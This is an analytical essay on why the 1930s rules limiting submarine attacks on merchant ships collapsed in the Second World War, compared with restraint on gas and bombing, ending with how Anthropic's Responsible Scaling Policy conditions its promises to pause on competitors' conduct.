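At Washington, the head of the Italian delegation asked for a clear definition of a merchant ship. Elihu Root, a former US secretary of state, replied that no term in international law was better understood and that a definition would only weaken it. Yet Britain and Germany had spent much of the war arguing whether a ship with a gun and orders to use it was still a merchant ship.

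The same powers tried again in London in 1930. Article 22 of the London Naval Treaty left out both the piracy clause and the ban on attacking trade. It held submarines to "the rules of International Law to which surface vessels are subject" and set a strict test for what counted as a place of safety. The only exceptions were for ships that persistently refused to stop or actively resisted search.

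The lawyers who drafted the article recorded that "merchant vessel" did not include a ship taking part in hostilities in a way that forfeited a merchant ship's immunities. They didn't say which acts forfeited them, so the wartime dispute about armed ships remained open. The Navy Department Library's *The Trial of Admiral Doenitz*, a 1946 report by three American naval officers, notes that the treaty didn't prohibit merchant ships from carrying guns, much less radios.

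A merchant ship fleeing a submarine might fire her gun only to make it dive, since it would then be too slow to catch her. A 1932 article published by the U.S. Naval Institute justified this as self-defence, but complained that the new treaty let a submarine torpedo a merchant ship merely for fleeing.

The treaty was due to expire at the end of 1936, except for Article 22, and France and Italy had never ratified it. On 6 November 1936, all five powers signed a protocol, the *Procès-Verbal*, which confirmed the article without changing it and invited other countries to join. Germany was the first to accept, according to Wilson's *Submarine and Place of Safety*. Afghanistan, Austria and Czechoslovakia joined in 1937, according to the UK government's *UK Depositary Status List*, but they had no coasts and so gave up nothing by joining.

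### Patrols against "pirates"

Britain and France enforced the rule once before the Second World War. In August and September 1937, during the Spanish Civil War, Italian submarines secretly attacked ships bound for the ports of the Spanish Republic. British intelligence could confirm that Italy was responsible but couldn't identify the submarines, as the historian Willard Frank explains in *Commerce Raiding*, a collection edited by Elleman and Paine (2013).

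On 14 September, nine countries meeting at Nyon in Switzerland agreed on naval patrols, mostly British and French, to attack any submarine that attacked a non-Spanish merchant ship in violation of the 1936 rules. They legally treated the unknown submarines as stateless pirates, so nobody had to accuse Italy. The attacks largely stopped, and Italy later joined the patrols. The Spanish Republic gave its own submarines such strict orders that their Soviet commanders complained they had no chance of success.

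The Nyon arrangement made breaking the rules more dangerous without making compliance any safer. That was enough to deter a government that denied involvement and could stop without admitting anything. The arrangement offered little protection in a war between Germany and Britain, because the Royal Navy would try to sink German submarines whether or not they followed the rules.

### How Germany relaxed its orders

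Germany entered the war with the 1936 Protocol written into the prize code that its submarine commanders carried. It had political reasons for this as well as respect for law. The historian Werner Rahn, in the same collection, writes that Hitler expected a short war and didn't want to spoil his chances of better relations with Britain by attacking its economy too harshly. The German naval staff expected a long war.

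On 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, the German submarine U-30 torpedoed the British liner *Athenia* without warning. Karl Dönitz, who commanded Germany's submarines, later said that U-30's captain had mistaken the ship for an auxiliary cruiser (a liner converted into a warship) and had disobeyed orders to spare passenger ships. The Germans altered the submarine's log to hide the attack. To the British, the attack looked like the start of unrestricted submarine warfare.

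Britain's merchant ships began the war unarmed, but the Admiralty had told their captains in 1938 how to use guns once they had them. Captains were to resist any submarine that clearly intended to capture their ship, which the prize rules allowed it to do. If the enemy began sinking ships without warning, captains could fire first. The Germans obtained a copy of these instructions.

British ships also had orders from the start to report by radio any submarine they sighted. A submarine that ordered a ship to stop gave her captain time to send a message, which might bring an aircraft or a destroyer. Any steamer with a radio could make it dangerous for a submarine to stay on the surface nearby, at least within reach of British forces, without the disguise and hidden crew that a Q-ship needed.

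Germany relaxed its orders in stages. The dates below come from the Navy Department Library, except 17 October, which Mallison and Mallison take from the argument of Dönitz's defence lawyer.

| Date | Time since 3 September 1939 | New German policy |
|---|---|---|
| 24 September 1939 | 3 weeks | Attack ships that use their radios when ordered to stop |
| 17 October 1939 | 6 weeks | Attack enemy merchant ships without warning |
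| 29 October 1939 | 8 weeks | Attack passenger ships under escort |
| 17 November 1939 | 11 weeks | Attack armed passenger liners |
| 24 November 1939 | 12 weeks | Warn neutral ships that they enter a large danger zone at their own risk |
| January 1940 | 4 months | Treat Greek ships in the danger zone as enemy ships |
| February 1940 | 5 months | Withdraw protection from neutral ships bound for enemy ports |

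Soon after 24 September, Germany also permitted attacks on ships that used their radios when they sighted a submarine, even if it had not yet ordered them to stop. In the First World War, Germany took two and a half years to begin its final campaign of unrestricted submarine warfare. This time it took six weeks to abandon warnings for enemy cargo ships and about five months to extend the policy to most neutral trade with Britain.

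British exploitation of the rules explains the start of this sequence better than it explains Germany's decision in February 1915. British ships reported submarines from the first day, and the first relaxation concerned radios. On the same day, Britain announced that it would soon arm all its merchant ships. Three days later, the Admiralty was planning to fit the faster ones with depth charges, which destroy submerged submarines.

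But some German officers were looking for a way to evade the rules before that announcement. A German memorandum of 22 September proposed sinking darkened ships without warning, passing on the order only by word of mouth, and writing in the log that the target had looked like a warship. Dönitz said the idea came from some young staff officer and nobody had approved it. The American officers concluded that Germany was anxious to escape the treaty's limits, which they thought made effective submarine warfare against trade impossible.

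Germany's treatment of neutral ships fits the exploitation theory poorly. In the shallow Bristol Channel, and later in other coastal waters, Germany secretly allowed submarines to torpedo neutral ships without warning. Captains were to fire only when nobody would see the torpedo's track, and to falsify their logs so that Germany could blame mines. Germany described its measures as retaliation against British breaches, but a government that believes in its right to retaliate has little reason to disguise the sinkings, and a secret reprisal can't serve its purpose of making the enemy change its behaviour.

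Passenger liners kept their protection longer than cargo ships, even while British troops were crossing to France. Dönitz said the Germans were cautious because they remembered the power of British propaganda in the previous war. Concern about neutral opinion had similarly restrained Germany in 1915 and 1916. But American pressure was now weaker. The United States had already barred its own merchant ships from the waters around Britain, which made another *Lusitania* or *Sussex* crisis less likely, and Germany declared its danger zone of 24 November over that same area.

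The rule also covered fewer ships as Britain organised convoys. At Dönitz's trial, both prosecution and defence accepted that a ship sailing under naval escort lost her right to a warning. A submarine could hardly have stopped and searched such a ship with warships nearby.

### The American order of 7 December 1941

The United States had gone to war in 1917 largely over unrestricted submarine warfare, but it adopted the practice itself within about five hours of the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor. At 5:52 p.m. Washington time on 7 December 1941, Admiral Harold Stark, the head of the US Navy, ordered his forces to "execute against Japan unrestricted air and submarine warfare". HistoryNet's *Execute Against Japan*, a review of a book on the decision, gives the time.

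Japan had not exploited American compliance, because American submarines had not yet fought under the prize rules. Holwitt (2009), in *Execute Against Japan*, describes the decision as unrestricted warfare "without provocation". He means that it wasn't a reprisal for Japanese attacks on merchant ships, since Pearl Harbor was a provocation in the ordinary sense. American planners could foresee, from the earlier war and the fighting in the Atlantic, that Japanese merchant ships would be dangerous to stop. Fear of exploitation may therefore have been a motive, but the order shows that a government can abandon the rule without first suffering from it.

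In March 1941, an admiral had proposed an unrestricted campaign in a memorandum. The General Board, the navy's senior advisory body, rejected the proposal, but Stark kept the memorandum. The expected military gain was large because Japan depended on imported oil and raw materials. The risk of conflict with neutral governments was small, and far lower than the Kaiser had faced, because the only important neutral shipping in the Pacific was Soviet.

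American submariners had trained for a different kind of war. The first submarine to leave Pearl Harbor on patrol carried a letter authorising it to ignore the prize rules. When the navy reissued its official instructions on the laws of war in April 1944, they still required American submarines to obey Article 22, which the submarines had been breaking for more than two years.

By Holwitt's count, the campaign sank 1,113 Japanese merchant ships, totalling almost 4.8 million tons. Japan had begun the war with about 6.3 million tons. About 27,000 Japanese merchant sailors died, and the blockade caused widespread hunger among soldiers and civilians. About 3,500 of the 16,000 American submariners who went to sea never returned. The campaign did to Japan roughly what Holtzendorff had promised to do to Britain, although it took years instead of five months.

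Once the order had removed the duty to warn ships, commanders had little guidance about what limits remained. In late 1943, Slade Cutter sank three Japanese fishing boats in three days, found no survivors, and asked the commander of the Pacific Fleet's submarines whether to continue. The admiral told him to let his conscience be his guide. Cutter stopped attacking fishing boats, but other commanders kept attacking them.

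Another commander, Dudley Morton, had already gone much further. In January 1943 he ordered his crew to fire at survivors of the transport *Buyo Maru* and their lifeboats, reasoning that any soldier who reached shore could kill Americans. Many of the men in the water were Indian prisoners of war from the British army. The sinking and what followed killed 195 of the prisoners and 87 Japanese, but nobody disciplined Morton.

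### The *Laconia*: rescue under attack

On the night of 12 September 1942, the German submarine U-156 torpedoed the British troopship *Laconia* in the South Atlantic. The submarine's commander, Werner Hartenstein, heard cries for help in Italian. The ship had been carrying some 1,800 prisoners of war from Italy, Germany's ally, as well as British soldiers and civilians.

Since early 1940, Dönitz's Standing Order 154 had told commanders not to pick up survivors or concern themselves with lifeboats. Hartenstein ignored it and took about 190 people aboard. He broadcast a call for help in plain language, promising not to attack any ship that came as long as nobody attacked him. Dönitz sent other submarines, and the Germans asked the Vichy French authorities at Dakar for ships.

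On 16 September, an American bomber from Ascension Island found U-156 on the surface, towing lifeboats and showing a Red Cross flag. The crew asked their base for instructions. Officers there knew of no friendly submarine in the area and ordered them to attack. The bombs nearly sank U-156, and Hartenstein abandoned the rescue. The next day an aircraft attacked U-506, which also had survivors on board.

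Dönitz responded on 17 September by forbidding all his submarines to pull people from the water, right capsized lifeboats or hand over food and water. Under the same order, they were still to capture captains and chief engineers. Mallison and Mallison consider the American attack a war crime on its face and blame it for the order and for many later deaths. The evidence supports their view of the attack more than their claim about what it caused. The earlier order already forbade rescue, and during the operation Dönitz had reprimanded another submarine's commander for looking after British and Polish survivors as well as Italians.

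The episode still shows how exposed a rescuer was. The Protocol required every submarine that sank a merchant ship to place the people aboard in safety, and doing so kept U-156 crowded and on the surface for days. Long-range aircraft could now find a submarine far out at sea, and a flag offered little protection when the airmen's superiors considered only whose submarine it was. The Americans hadn't planned to exploit the rule, as Q-ship crews had, but a submarine commander who heard about the attack would have had the same reason to leave survivors behind.

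### The judgment on Dönitz

After the war, the Allies tried Dönitz at Nuremberg, partly for waging unrestricted submarine warfare in breach of the 1936 Protocol. The International Military Tribunal reached different conclusions on armed British ships, neutral ships and the rescue of survivors.

The judges declined to convict him for attacks on armed British merchant ships. They noted that Britain had armed its ships, sailed many in convoy and ordered them to report submarines, which made them part of the navy's warning system. Their reasoning came close to answering the question Root had dismissed in 1922, but only after the war was over.

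The judges did hold that Dönitz's orders to sink neutral ships without warning in the danger zones broke the Protocol. Governments knew about such zones from the First World War when they agreed to the Protocol, and they made no exception for them. According to the trial transcript published by Harvard Law School, Dönitz's lawyer had argued that Germany let Swedish, Swiss and Turkish trade cross its zones along agreed routes, and that its submarines left neutral ships alone outside the zones.

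Mallison and Mallison call the distinction between British and neutral ships unworkable, because many neutral ships sailed in the same convoys as British ones. From the summer of 1940, a neutral ship also needed a British warrant to use any port in the Commonwealth, and Britain used this requirement to draw neutral shipping into its service. Their criticism is strong for the later part of the war, but it doesn't justify Germany's secret attacks on neutral ships in the winter of 1939–40, before the warrant scheme existed.

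The judges found the evidence too uncertain to show that Dönitz had deliberately ordered the killing of survivors, though they strongly censured the ambiguous wording of the *Laconia* order. They still held that his orders not to rescue people broke the Protocol. The defence had argued that aircraft made rescue impossible, but the judges replied that a commander who couldn't rescue a ship's crew had to let the ship pass, as the Washington treaty would also have required. By this reading, the enemy could protect all its merchant ships by making rescue too dangerous.

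Dönitz received ten years in prison, but the judges stated that they had not based the sentence on his breaches of submarine law. Their main reasons were that the British Admiralty had ordered its forces in May 1940 to sink all ships on sight in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway, and that the United States had waged unrestricted submarine warfare in the Pacific from its first day in the war.

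The second fact came from Admiral Chester Nimitz, who had commanded the US Pacific Fleet. Harbin's *Sinking the "Fellowship of the Sea"* recounts that Dönitz's lawyer, Otto Kranzbühler, asked to send Nimitz written questions, and the American judge Francis Biddle insisted that the court allow it. Nimitz answered that American submarines generally didn't rescue enemy survivors if doing so would put the submarine in undue additional danger or stop it from carrying out its mission. He added that Japanese merchant ships were usually armed and always tried to attack submarines. The Americans had already abandoned the prize rules on the first day of the war, so these attacks may explain only why they didn't return to the rules later.

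Mallison and Mallison take the similar conduct of all the major navies as evidence that the Protocol had never protected merchant ships that helped the war effort. But the navies could equally have all been breaking the rule, and the US Navy's instructions of 1944 support that explanation. Harbin concludes that the trial made breaches of the Protocol unpunishable in practice, and warns that keeping unrealistic rules can weaken respect for law.

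Courts did enforce the ban on killing survivors, at least against the losing side. In March 1944 the crew of U-852 spent about five hours firing at survivors and wreckage from the Greek steamer *Peleus*. A British military court sentenced the commander, Heinz Eck, and two of his officers to death. Eck argued that he had to destroy the wreckage so that aircraft wouldn't find his submarine, but an experienced German commander testified that the approved way to escape was to leave at high speed. A submarine could therefore obey this ban without exposing itself as it would in a rescue.

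The 1936 Protocol is still in force. In 1994, a group of legal and naval experts produced the San Remo Manual, a non-binding restatement of the law of naval war. It keeps the Protocol's duties but allows warships to attack on sight any enemy merchant ship armed heavily enough to damage them. Holwitt reports that the drafters thought it unrealistic to expect an enemy to tell whether a gun was for attack or defence. Lansing made much the same argument in January 1916.

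## Comparisons with other restraints in war

Germany went to war in 1939 under treaties that limited both submarines and poison gas. Within six weeks it stopped warning enemy cargo ships before attacking them, yet Germany and Britain never used gas against each other's forces or cities. Surfacing was dangerous for submarines, Germany hoped to cut off Britain's supplies, and the law was vague. All three encouraged Germany to stop giving warnings, so the naval record alone can't show which mattered most or explain why the two countries didn't use gas on each other.

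### Three limits in one war

The political scientist Jeffrey Legro (1995), in *Cooperation under Fire*, compared three limits that governments tried to keep during the Second World War: on submarine attacks against civilian ships, on the bombing of civilian targets and on chemical weapons. He judged restraint by conduct, asking whether each country's forces stayed within the limits their governments had accepted. But he also asked what each government wanted in the first place, which most game-theory models take as given. He considered three explanations:

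- Balance of power: a government keeps a limit as long as breaking it would bring no advantage over the enemy.
- International norms: a limit holds better if it is clear, long established and widely accepted.
- Organisational culture: a military's beliefs and habits shape what its government wants. A service that has built its plans around a restricted weapon presses to use it, and a service that thinks the weapon marginal leaves it alone, even when using it might help.

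Legro concluded that organisational culture explained the record best. Norms explain the submarine case poorly. Article 22 was specific, and every major naval power had accepted it by 1939, while no treaty in force dealt specifically with bombing from the air. Yet the submarine rule was among the first that belligerents abandoned.

Culture could explain why British submarines kept to the prize rules longer than German ones. Dönitz had prepared his submarines to attack trade, whereas the Royal Navy thought of submarines mainly as weapons against warships. British submarines followed the rules until the spring of 1940, months after Germany had stopped warning British ships. If reciprocity alone had restrained Britain, it should have dropped the rules sooner. But Germany had few merchant ships at sea for British submarines to sink, so the balance of power explains Britain's restraint about as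 well as culture does.

The American order of December 1941 is harder to reconcile with Legro's theory. The US Navy had trained its submariners to attack warships and to observe the prize rules, yet it abandoned those rules within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. Culture also explains admirals' recommendations better than it explains their governments' decisions. In May 1916, for example, the Kaiser put Germany's submarines back under the prize rules against the wishes of the fleet's commander.

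### Why neither side used gas

An earlier attempt to restrict the use of gas had already failed. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, a 2022 report by Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth for the Center for a New American Security, recounts how the Hague Declaration of 1899 banned projectiles filled with gas but not gas released from canisters. Germany used that loophole in the First World War, and both sides then used gas on a large scale. The nature of the weapon therefore did not guarantee that armies would refrain from using it in the next war.

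By 1939 both sides had gas masks, stocks of gas, and aircraft that could drop it on cities. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas in war, but Britain, France and the Soviet Union had declared that the ban would no longer bind them if an enemy broke it. The table compares the gas ban with the two limits that failed between Britain and Germany.

| | Poison gas | Submarine attacks on merchant ships | Bombing of cities |
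|---|---|---|---|
| Was a breach easy to recognise? | Yes, because any use was a breach | Often not, because it depended on what the ship had done | Often not, because bombs aimed at factories also hit homes |
| Could the victim retaliate in kind? | Yes | Britain hardly could, for lack of German ships to sink | Yes |
| Military value | Moderate against troops with masks | Very high for Germany | High in the view of British air commanders |
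| Did compliance expose the complier to attack? | Very little | Yes, on the surface and during rescues | Yes, because accurate bombing meant flying by day |
| Result | Held | Collapsed | Collapsed |

The gas ban required armies not to use gas, while the prize rules required a submarine to carry out a long procedure in front of the enemy. An army that kept its gas in storage gave up an advantage but did not make its soldiers easier to shoot. It could also issue masks and keep its own gas ready, which limited what it would lose if the enemy struck first (the "sucker's payoff" in a repeated prisoner's dilemma). A submarine had no comparable protection while it waited beside a steamer for the crew to get into the lifeboats.

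Gas still had some military value, even against protected troops. According to the CNAS report, a gas mask makes it hard to breathe, narrows a soldier's view and spoils his aim, so even the threat of gas slows an army down. But if both sides used gas, both armies would slow down. German leaders, by contrast, hoped that submarines might win the war.

The strongest evidence that fear of retaliation mattered is the choice of victims. Germany murdered prisoners with gas in its extermination camps, but Scharre and Lamberth note that it never used gas against powers able to retaliate in kind. Japan used gas against Chinese forces, which couldn't retaliate with gas. More recently, the Syrian leader Bashar al-Assad gassed his own people, and he didn't have to fear a gas attack in return.

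That fear was partly based on a mistake. Germany had developed nerve agents, which were far deadlier than anything in the Allied stockpiles, but in 1943 a chemical expert told Hitler that the Allies could probably make them too, when in fact the Allies had none. If Germany's leaders had known this, the country might have gained from striking first, although Allied bombers could still have dropped mustard gas on German cities.

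Churchill wanted to consider using poison gas in July 1944, when German flying bombs were hitting London. His military advisers opposed it, partly because Germany would retaliate. This episode fits both the retaliation theory and Legro's argument about military culture, since British commanders had little enthusiasm for gas anyway. Fear of retaliation is a weaker explanation for Germany's restraint in the spring of 1945, when its leaders had little left to protect. But they had also lost control of the air by then, so they may have been unable to use gas effectively.

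The ban on gas also survived an accident. In December 1943, a German air raid on the Italian port of Bari hit an American ship secretly carrying mustard gas bombs, which were kept in case the Americans needed to retaliate. The gas killed dozens of people, but neither side treated the release as a first use. It came from a ship's cargo and not from a gas attack, and both governments had good reasons not to start a gas war over it.

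### Bombing as a second failure

Britain and Germany could both bomb cities, so the ability to retaliate can't by itself explain why one limit held and another failed. Hitler at first refrained from ordering attacks on British cities because he feared Britain would retaliate, according to Scharre and Lamberth. He had not held back from bombing Warsaw in 1939 or Rotterdam in May 1940, and neither Poland nor the Netherlands could bomb Berlin. In August 1940, German aircraft hit central London at night by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin the next night, and Germany began its sustained attack on London in September.

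This may have been partly an accidental escalation between two sides relying on reciprocity, but Britain had already begun bombing industry in the Ruhr in May, and some of those bombs were bound to hit homes. Its air force had long argued that bombing an enemy's homeland could win a war, while the German air force had trained largely to support the army. Legro's theory therefore helps explain why Britain was so ready to widen its attacks.

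Complying with the limit on bombing was also dangerous. To hit a factory without hitting the streets around it, crews had to see their target, which meant flying by day, when German fighters could find them more easily. After heavy losses in December 1939, British bombers flew mainly at night. A British study in 1941 found that only about a third of the crews who thought they had attacked their target had come within five miles of it. In February 1942, Britain ordered its bombers to concentrate on the morale of German civilians, which in practice meant bombing residential districts.

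German fighters thus made careful bombing more dangerous, much as guns on merchant ships made it more dangerous to stop those ships lawfully. Germany built its fighters to shoot down bombers and did not want to push British crews towards bombing cities, which shows that a rule can become harder to follow without anyone intending to exploit it.

### Compliance across the twentieth century

Three limits in one war are too few to support a general rule. *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (Morrow 2007) analyzes compliance statistically across many wars. The data cover interstate wars from the Boxer Rebellion of 1899 to the Gulf War of 1991, as the legal scholar Adam Chilton explains in a review of Morrow's later book. Morrow divides each war into pairs of opposing states, such as the United States and Japan in the Second World War.

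For each pair, Morrow graded how well each side complied in nine areas, on a four-step scale from full compliance to none. The areas are aerial bombing, armistices, chemical and biological weapons, the treatment of civilians, cultural property, declarations of war, conduct on the high seas, prisoners of war, and the wounded. The prize rules fall under conduct on the high seas. The grades reflect how common and serious the breaches were.

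Morrow found that democracies were more likely to comply with a treaty if they had ratified it, while ratification made no difference to how other states behaved. When both sides had ratified, each side's conduct followed the other's more closely. He argues that a treaty publicly establishes what both sides should expect, and that each side then enforces it by threatening to answer breaches in kind.

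Reciprocity can also spread a breach. In a chapter on patterns of compliance, Morrow (2014) expects some parties to break the rules for military advantage and some individual soldiers to break them without orders. The enemy may respond in kind to either sort of breach. A treaty that both sides have ratified could therefore make compliance more likely at first, but make the rule fail faster once one side breaks it. Accidental defections endangered cooperation in the laboratory games in a similar way.

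Compliance was best on chemical and biological weapons and worst on the treatment of civilians. Morrow's book, *Order within Anarchy*, attributes such differences partly to how easily individuals can break a rule. A soldier can kill a prisoner without telling anyone, but he can't use gas unless his superiors supply it. A submarine commander falls between these extremes, as U-30's unauthorised attack on the *Athenia* showed.

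*Order within Anarchy* also finds that violations tend to occur early in a war. The submarine campaigns of the Second World War fit this pattern well, but the final collapse in 1917 fits it poorly.

*Covenants Without the Sword* (2006), by Benjamin Valentino, Paul Huth and Sarah Croco, examines all interstate wars from 1900 to 2003 and finds no evidence that states that had signed the Hague or Geneva Conventions intentionally killed fewer civilians than states that hadn't. This was also true of democracies, and of wars in which both sides had signed.

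Valentino, Huth and Croco argue that states kill civilians when they expect it to help defeat the enemy. In their data, states killed more civilians when they had ambitious war aims and when they fought long wars, wars of attrition or campaigns against guerrillas. Holtzendorff's plan of December 1916 fits this account closely.

The two statistical studies conflict less than they seem to. Morrow graded compliance in nine areas and found it was worst in the treatment of civilians, whose deaths Valentino and colleagues counted. Treaties may limit the use of gas but do little to protect civilians when a government thinks killing them will help it win. The studies do disagree about democracies. Morrow found that ratification predicted democracies' compliance across the nine areas together, while Valentino and colleagues found no such effect on the number of civilians democracies killed.

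### Which kinds of limits last

Scharre and Lamberth cover far more agreements than Legro, from ancient bans on poison to modern treaties, but less systematically than the statistical studies. They ask whether states want a limit on a weapon and whether those states can make it work. States want a limit more if the weapon seems horrible and less if it is useful. A workable limit needs a clear line, forces that can comply, and some way to check on others. It also helps if only a few countries have to agree.

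In their account, complete bans have usually done better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. They count the bans on exploding bullets and blinding lasers among the successes, and the rules on submarine warfare and bombing among the failures. They suggest that complete bans on submarines and military aircraft might have lasted. At sea, nobody tested a complete ban on attacking trade, because France never ratified the Washington treaty of 1922.

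The CNAS report acknowledges that many of the weapons states have banned completely were also not very useful. The ban on blinding lasers still lets armies dazzle enemy soldiers temporarily, so they give up little by obeying it. A ban on submarines would have taken away a weaker navy's main weapon against Britain, so it might have failed even though it was simple.

In 2025, Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland decided to leave the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, arguing that they needed mines to deter Russia, which had never accepted the ban. The treaty denied them a defensive weapon that their likely enemy could use, though it didn't require their soldiers to expose themselves, as the prize rules did with submarines. A complete ban can therefore still put those who comply at a disadvantage that rivals can exploit.

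Some complicated agreements have lasted for years, such as the nuclear treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia. But only two governments had to agree to those treaties, and the rules applied in peacetime. Even so, the United States left the treaty on missile defences in 2002 and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019. New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026.

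Scharre and Lamberth think that making an agreement legally binding has little or no effect on whether it succeeds. They point out that the United States and the Soviet Union refrained from pursuing some weapons without any formal agreement. This is hard to reconcile with Morrow's results on ratification, unless ratification matters mainly because the enemy learns from it what to expect. The enemy could learn the same thing from a clear informal understanding.

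Fear of punishment can also restrain armies without any agreement between governments. In the First World War, Germany withdrew a saw-backed bayonet after reports that British and French troops were torturing and killing soldiers they caught with one. The soldiers who carried the weapon bore the risk themselves, and their army gave up little by replacing it with an ordinary bayonet.

According to the CNAS report, clear limits are likely to be much harder to set for military AI. "No gas" is easy to understand, but "no AI" would cover everything from weapons to maintenance software. A missile with banned software can look identical to one without it, and a government could change the software as soon as inspectors leave. The report therefore suggests limiting things that rivals can observe, such as the size of drones or access to specialised chips.

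### Few cases and disputed coding

Legro's comparison has the advantage of holding the war and most of the governments constant, but it covers only three limits, and the competing explanations often predict the same outcome. Gas differed from submarines in all four of the features compared earlier, so that pair alone can't show which feature mattered. Bombing shows that the ability to retaliate in kind wasn't enough to preserve restraint, but none of the three cases separates the danger of complying with a limit from the military value of the weapon. A better test would be a case in which states could safely comply with a limit on a highly valued weapon.

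Morrow's data contain many more observations, but one large war supplies many pairs of states whose conduct wasn't independent. Britain's treatment of German prisoners, for instance, could affect how Germany treated prisoners from Britain's allies. Grading compliance also requires judgement about which rules applied. A German attack on an armed steamer in 1916 was a breach under the British reading of the law but lawful under the German one. Historians disagree about such cases even with both sides' archives open.

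Comparing states that ratified a treaty with states that didn't is also an unreliable way to measure the treaty's effect. Governments may ratify the rules they already intend to keep, in which case the comparison overestimates the effect by including restraint that would have happened anyway. The comparison can also underestimate the effect because, as the political scientist Beth Simmons points out, states that haven't ratified a treaty may still adopt its norms. The United States, for example, hadn't ratified the Geneva Protocol when it fought the Second World War, but it didn't use gas.

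These studies make it hard to argue that agreements never restrain governments at war, or that a clear and widely accepted rule is enough to restrain them. They provide much weaker evidence about whether an enemy can exploit compliance, because neither statistical study measured whether an enemy could make compliance more dangerous. Scharre and Lamberth come closest when they ask whether forces are able to comply, but their question covers both dangers the enemy can increase and difficulties that exist whatever the enemy does, such as a submarine's lack of room for survivors.

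## What AI developers' safety frameworks say about rivals

Britain, France and the Soviet Union accepted the 1925 gas ban on condition that it would stop binding them if an enemy broke it. Several AI developers have written comparable conditions into their frontier safety frameworks. Anthropic's conditions are the most elaborate, and its Responsible Scaling Policy was the first such framework. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks.

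### How the promise to pause changed

In September 2023, Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures they required. Mowshowitz quotes this promise in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical essay from April 2026. The policy grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter levels for more capable models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

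Even the first version made an exception for rivals, and Anthropic changed the terms several times:

| Version | How competitors affected the promise |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of its capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards |
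| 3.0, February 2026 | Anthropic promises to delay its most advanced models only in two situations, both of which depend on competitors |
| 3.1, April 2026 | The same promises, with a clarification that Anthropic may also pause in other situations |
| 3.4, July 2026 | The same promises, with a revised definition of the models they cover |

The revisions missing from the table didn't concern competitors. Version 3.4 was still the current policy in mid-November 2026.

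Anthropic also relaxed some requirements for reasons unrelated to rivals. In October 2024 it extended the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, because the shorter interval had pushed its teams to test often instead of thoroughly. It also admitted that it had finished its latest round three days late. In May 2025, the month it first applied its ASL-3 safeguards, it dropped the requirement that they prevent sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic argued that few employees could carry out such a theft, and that the main biological danger came from large numbers of users. That is plausible, but the timing is also consistent with Anthropic adjusting the standard to one it could meet.

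Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy separated what the company would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. The two are close for models that could help people with basic scientific training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. For these models, Anthropic promises to keep its ASL-3 safeguards or better, and expects them to meet the industry standard it recommends.

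Anthropic's recommendations and its own plans are much further apart for models that could automate AI research. It recommends that a developer of such models be able to argue strongly that even state-backed attackers couldn't cause a catastrophe by stealing or misusing them, and to show that its own staff, including its chief executive, couldn't get around its internal rules. Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security research projects, keep central records of all critical AI development, test its models' behaviour more systematically, and publish the results. It writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

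### The three promises in Appendix A

Anthropic promises to go further if its competitors' positions allow it. These commitments first appeared in Appendix A of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), and the three situations they cover are the same in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Situation | Evidence that triggers the promise | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
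| Anthropic is in the lead | It has a highly capable model, or will imminently have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | There is strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or soon will, can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | To delay as needed until it reduces risk at least as much as they do, as far as it can tell |
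| A competitor has a better safeguard | There is strong evidence that the safeguard is a significant improvement on Anthropic's own, and Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying anything |

The first promise applies only while Anthropic is ahead. Anthropic therefore accepts the kind of loss that a leader takes by waiting in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but only up to the size of its lead.

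The second promise depends on every relevant competitor. If four companies are close to a highly capable model and three of them have excellent safeguards, the fourth can release Anthropic from its promise by having poor ones. Keeping its safeguards secret would have the same effect, since Anthropic would then lack strong evidence about them.

Anthropic acknowledges that it will often have too little information to tell whether a situation applies and will then use its best judgement. The two promises to delay require clear or strong evidence, so doubt about competitors usually makes a delay less likely. Requiring strong evidence makes sense for a company that thinks holding back alone would be very damaging.

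Neither promise to delay covers the situation developers fear most, in which a competitor is close behind and has weak or unknown safeguards. Since April 2026, the appendix has included a statement that Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing even in cases it doesn't list, but it doesn't specify what would lead the company to pause.

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. If it goes ahead despite a high level of risk across the industry, partly on the grounds that its own models add little to that risk, the report must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' and explain how the comparison affected its decision. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy must approve the report and, if that argument plays a major role, so must the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body meant to hold Anthropic to its public mission.

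### When is a model "highly capable"?

Both promises to delay apply only to highly capable models, and Anthropic has revised its definition of these twice since February 2026. In version 3.0, these were models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate of progress or researchers' productivity. Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it meant the rate of progress, which is harder to double.

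In Version 3.4's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined improvement of 3 × 3, or ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, for an improvement of 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

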